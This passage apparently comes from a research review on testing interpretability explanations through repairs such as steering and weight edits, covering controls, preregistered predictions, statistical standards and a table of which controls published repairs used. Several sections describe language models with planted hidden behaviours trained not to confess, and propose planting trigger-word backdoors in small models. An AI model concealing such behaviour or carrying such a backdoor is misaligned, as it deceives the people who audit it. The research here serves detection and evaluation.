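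Agarwal and colleagues tried a version of this by transferring the average state from error runs. At the strongest setting, the transfer broke 79 of 107 correct answers in Mistral-Small but none of 130 in Llama. The test therefore gives no evidence that the transferred state causes Llama's errors, even though subtracting the direction changes Llama's signs. The Mistral result is also hard to interpret, because steering that model disrupted every kind of answer.

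A repair can also work through activity that the model never shows by itself. To guard against this, the researcher can record where ordinary successful runs lie along the direction and keep the edited state within, say, the middle 95 per cent of that range. The mild version of the steering for needless questions did something similar. In the sign experiments, complete solutions often ended without a readable answer when the push was strong, probably because it disturbed more than the sign. Agarwal and colleagues therefore scored mainly the next sign in a solution the model had already written. Staying within the normal range isn't a complete safeguard, because Liu and Chen's hidden pathways could be active even when the edited state looked ordinary.

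### Trying the repair on other cases

An explanation may fit only the failures that led to it, so the researcher should choose the site, direction and strength on one set of failures, then test the repair once on another. Zavattari and colleagues found that intervening at the site they had chosen on training cases turned 72 per cent of OLMo-3's needless questions into actions. Choosing the site that did best on the test cases would have raised the figure to 80 per cent.

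The researcher should also run the unmodified model through the same test code. A bug in the OLMo-3 experiments attached the word "user" to some of the model's replies, which made the unmodified model look worse than it was and every repair look better. Zavattari and colleagues found the bug by comparing the model's score with its earlier behaviour.

Checking for side effects tests whether the repair removed a broader behaviour that includes the failure. Unrelated benchmarks can reveal general damage, but correct answers that closely resemble the failures are a better test of the explanation. On determinants, subtracting the "minus" direction corrected 33 of Llama's errors. It also broke 131 of the 138 correct answers with a minus sign, but none of the 72 with a plus sign. As Agarwal and colleagues conclude, the direction therefore represents "minus" rather than "wrong sign". A test of general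 knowledge might have missed the damage to the minus answers.

### Predicting something other than the fix

An explanation may name the right part but misdescribe what it does, as in the Sydney case, where "the best-known city" could be confused with "the most populous city". Lee and colleagues give a similar example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, where a neuron makes a translation model choose the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could be responding to either doctors or men. Testing it on sentences about men with other jobs would show which explanation is right.

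*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) calls for predictions that differ from those of a reasonable baseline, and for checking whether another plausible mechanism would predict the same thing. One such prediction failed in the sign study. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish *stamps*, layers that push for a minus whatever the model is writing, from *amplifiers*, which reinforce whichever sign the model has already chosen. They propose that steering changes the sign more easily in models with stamps than in those with amplifiers. But on integration problems, steering changed 81 per cent of the wrong minuses in Llama, their clearest amplifier, and 37 per cent in Qwen, their clearest stamp.

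### Fixing predictions in advance

A researcher who tries enough sites, strengths and pass marks will usually find a combination that looks like a success. Recording the choices and the expected result beforehand prevents this, provided readers can check when the record was made. Agarwal and colleagues stored their predictions in a version-control system before scoring the held-out cases, and 23 of 29 were correct. Several of the correct predictions were that steering would fail in Phi-4, so this figure is not the repair's success rate.

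Zavattari and colleagues kept their predictions in their own notes and acknowledge that readers have to take their word for the timing. A good plan specifies what to conclude from every possible outcome. They had decided beforehand that if their two rules for choosing where to train disagreed, the result would determine which was better, but they had no plan for both rules failing, as happened in Phi-4.

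One possible outcome of a repair test is that the test itself didn't work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) lists each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable, and never moves an unscoreable one into another group. A prediction is unscoreable if the measurement or the intervention turns out to be invalid. Basu and colleagues' SAE intervention on medical hazards, which changed no scores, might belong in the unscoreable group.

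### How the proposed standards differ

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud) makes the most demanding proposal of 2026, which has three stages. In the Predict stage, the researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism, registers it and tests it on networks that nobody has examined yet. In the Intervene stage, the researcher runs interventions at a range of strengths, with controls. In the Validate stage, the researcher tests whether the claim holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

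Bugaud applied this framework to simple recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence step by step. The claim was about dimensions of the network's state that don't vary with the input. Predictions on 300 new networks had an AUROC of 0.97. Changing the weights broke the mechanism as expected in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet their registered thresholds, so the procedure can reject hypotheses as well as confirm them. However, the framework covers claims about a population of models, and a researcher can't train 300 versions of a frontier model. The interventions also broke a mechanism, which is easier than repairing a failure.

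Lee and colleagues say that a claim should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but they don't specify the statistics. By predictive they mean anticipating failures nobody has seen, whereas Bugaud asks for correct forecasts on new networks. They separately require that repeated analyses find the same mechanism. They assess four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Probes meet only reproducibility, and concept bottleneck models, which make their predictions through concepts that experts have named, meet only falsifiability. SAEs fail on reproducibility but might meet the other two standards.

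*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a protocol for the interventions. The researcher removes the proposed parts, replaces everything else, swaps the parts' values between inputs and checks other behaviours. In the first two tests, the researcher compares the results with those for random parts of matched size. This would catch a poorly chosen set of parts, but it doesn't require the researcher to predict the result beforehand. Joshi and colleagues add that the researcher should say which other explanations fit the evidence as well as the preferred one.

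Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with a narrower problem, which is how precisely an experiment has measured its effect. The method gives confidence intervals that remain valid even if the researcher watches the results come in or directs more tests at suspected failures. One version builds on Hoeffding's inequality. For a success rate measured once on $n$ independent cases, that inequality gives a 95 per cent margin of

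$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}},$$

or about 21 percentage points for 40 cases and 7 for 400. Checking the results repeatedly requires wider margins. A second version, which adapts to how much the results vary, reduced the cost of certifying a result by a factor of 10 to 30. Neither version can show that an explanation is right, since a repair at the wrong site can have a very precise success rate.

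### An invented example

Suppose a translation model sometimes drops the word "not". A researcher names one attention head as the cause, and training a small edit there fixes the failure. The numbers in this example are invented. We assume a repair like this succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the explanation is true. The researcher runs three controls to estimate how often it succeeds when the explanation is false. The last column assumes a reader who starts out 50 per cent confident in the explanation.

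| Control | Result | Likelihood ratio so far | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size at the named head | 5 of 100 fix the failure | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 | 95% |
| Equally well-trained edits at 100 other heads | 45 of 100 fix the failure | 0.90 / 0.45 = 2 | 67% |
| Reverse change at the named head and at the 45 heads that passed | produces the failure at the named head and at 3 of the 45 | 0.72 / 0.03 = 24 | 96% |

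The ratio of 18 is misleading because it compares a trained edit with untrained random directions. Training at other heads gives a fairer estimate of how often a trained edit succeeds when the explanation is wrong. The ratio of 2 from that control should therefore replace the 18, and the two ratios shouldn't be multiplied.

For the reverse change, the researcher copies a head's output from a sentence in which the model dropped "not" into sentences it translates correctly. Suppose this makes the model drop "not" 80 per cent of the time if the named head is the cause. Only 3 of the 100 other heads pass both tests, so the ratio for both results together is

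$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.80}{0.45 \times 3/45} = \frac{0.72}{0.03} = 24.$$

If the reverse change had not produced the failure at the named head, the ratio would have been 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43. The reader's confidence would then have dropped to 30 per cent, below where it started, even though the repair worked.

The figure of 24 is uncertain. With 3 passes in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent, which puts the ratio between about 8 and 116. The 90 and 80 per cent figures are guesses. To measure them, researchers would need many repairs based on explanations they know to be true.

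### Models with a planted fault

Researchers can plant the cause of a failure themselves, so that they know the correct explanation. Boglioni and colleagues explain that, in an ordinary model, checking one localization method against another shows only whether the two agree, and both may be wrong.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to contain known circuits, which researchers can use to evaluate methods for finding circuits. On these models, the automated search ACDC did substantially better than two versions of subnetwork probing, but was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG. The mechanisms planted in these models aren't necessarily faults, however.

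*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with planted hidden behaviours that they were trained not to confess. It measures how often an AI investigator discovers the behaviour, not whether it can explain or repair it. The investigator did best with tools that don't look inside the model. Its success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, so a benchmark that plants every fault in the same way could give misleading results.

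Unlearning research provides the closest measurements of how often a repair succeeds when the explanation behind it is wrong. Lee and colleagues found that training the wrong weights removed planted facts just as well as training the right ones. Boglioni and colleagues applied three existing methods to four kinds of personal detail in their smaller model, and their results allow a rough estimate of the success rate. None of the methods was much better than chance at targeting the right weights. If we count a removal as successful when less than 10 per cent of the detail's tokens still match, 6 of the 12 attempts succeeded. The oracle, which was given the right weights, succeeded in all four of its attempts.

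This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2 for a removal judged only by the model's answers. The estimate rests on very few cases, and the oracle also used a different training objective. But results from *DataTrace* (2026) give a similar ratio, though for faults in data-processing pipelines, not neural networks. Blind patches, which filled in missing values or deleted duplicates without diagnosis, fixed 51 per cent of the visible faults but located only 6 per cent. Undoing the actual fault worked 94 per cent of the time, so the ratio is about 1.9. These results count against the proposal in the research agenda *automated interpretability driven model auditing and control* to treat intervention outcomes as the ground truth for interpretability.

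Neither estimate covers steering, patching or edits that correct an answer. Researchers could measure the rate for these with planted backdoors, which are faults that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. They would train each of 100 copies of a small model to make a particular error after a trigger word, changing only a randomly chosen set of heads and neurons. For each copy, they would write down the true explanation and three plausible false ones, such as the best-scoring wrong answers from an automated search.

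A second team would then attempt a repair based on each explanation, without knowing which ones are true and with the same time and computing power for each. The success rates under true and false explanations would give the likelihood ratio for each type of repair. If 10 per cent of repairs based on 300 false explanations succeeded, the margin of error on that rate would be about 3 percentage points. Running the controls on every repair would also show how much each control adds.

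Results from planted faults might not carry over fully to natural failures. Boglioni and colleagues note that ordinary models may not store memories in one place, and Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether findings from planted facts extend to models that learned by updating all their weights. Testing repairs on planted faults that span larger and smaller parts of the model would show how much this matters.

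### Which controls the main repairs had

In the table, "yes" means someone ran the control, whether or not the result favoured the explanation. For truthfulness and facts, for example, the comparison with other sites counted against it. "Partly" means someone ran a weaker version, and a dash means no such test is known. Sandoval's row follows the paper's own account, despite its inconsistencies.

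| Repair | Other sites, equal effort | Random direction, equal size | Failure induced | New failures | Side effects | Normal dose | Second prediction | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words (Yona and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Colours (Merullo and colleagues) | – | – | – | – | partly | – | yes | – |
| Gender in biographies (Marks and colleagues) | partly | – | – | yes | – | – | – | partly |
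| Truthfulness (Wang and Veitch) | yes | – | – | – | partly | – | – | – |
| Facts (Meng and colleagues; Hase and colleagues) | yes | – | – | partly | partly | – | – | – |
| 9.8 and 9.11, Bible neurons (Transluce) | partly | – | – | partly | – | – | – | – |
| 9.8 and 9.11, layer 10 (Sandoval) | partly | – | yes | partly | – | yes | – | – |
| Wrong names (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
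| School mathematics (Liu and colleagues) | yes | – | – | partly | partly | – | – | – |
| Athletes' sports (Guo and colleagues) | partly | – | – | partly | yes | – | yes | – |
| Needless questions (Zavattari and colleagues) | partly | partly | – | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes |
| Emergent misalignment (Nadaf) | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Medical hazards (Basu and colleagues) | – | partly | – | – | partly | – | – | – |
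| Wrong signs (Agarwal and colleagues) | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | – | yes | yes |
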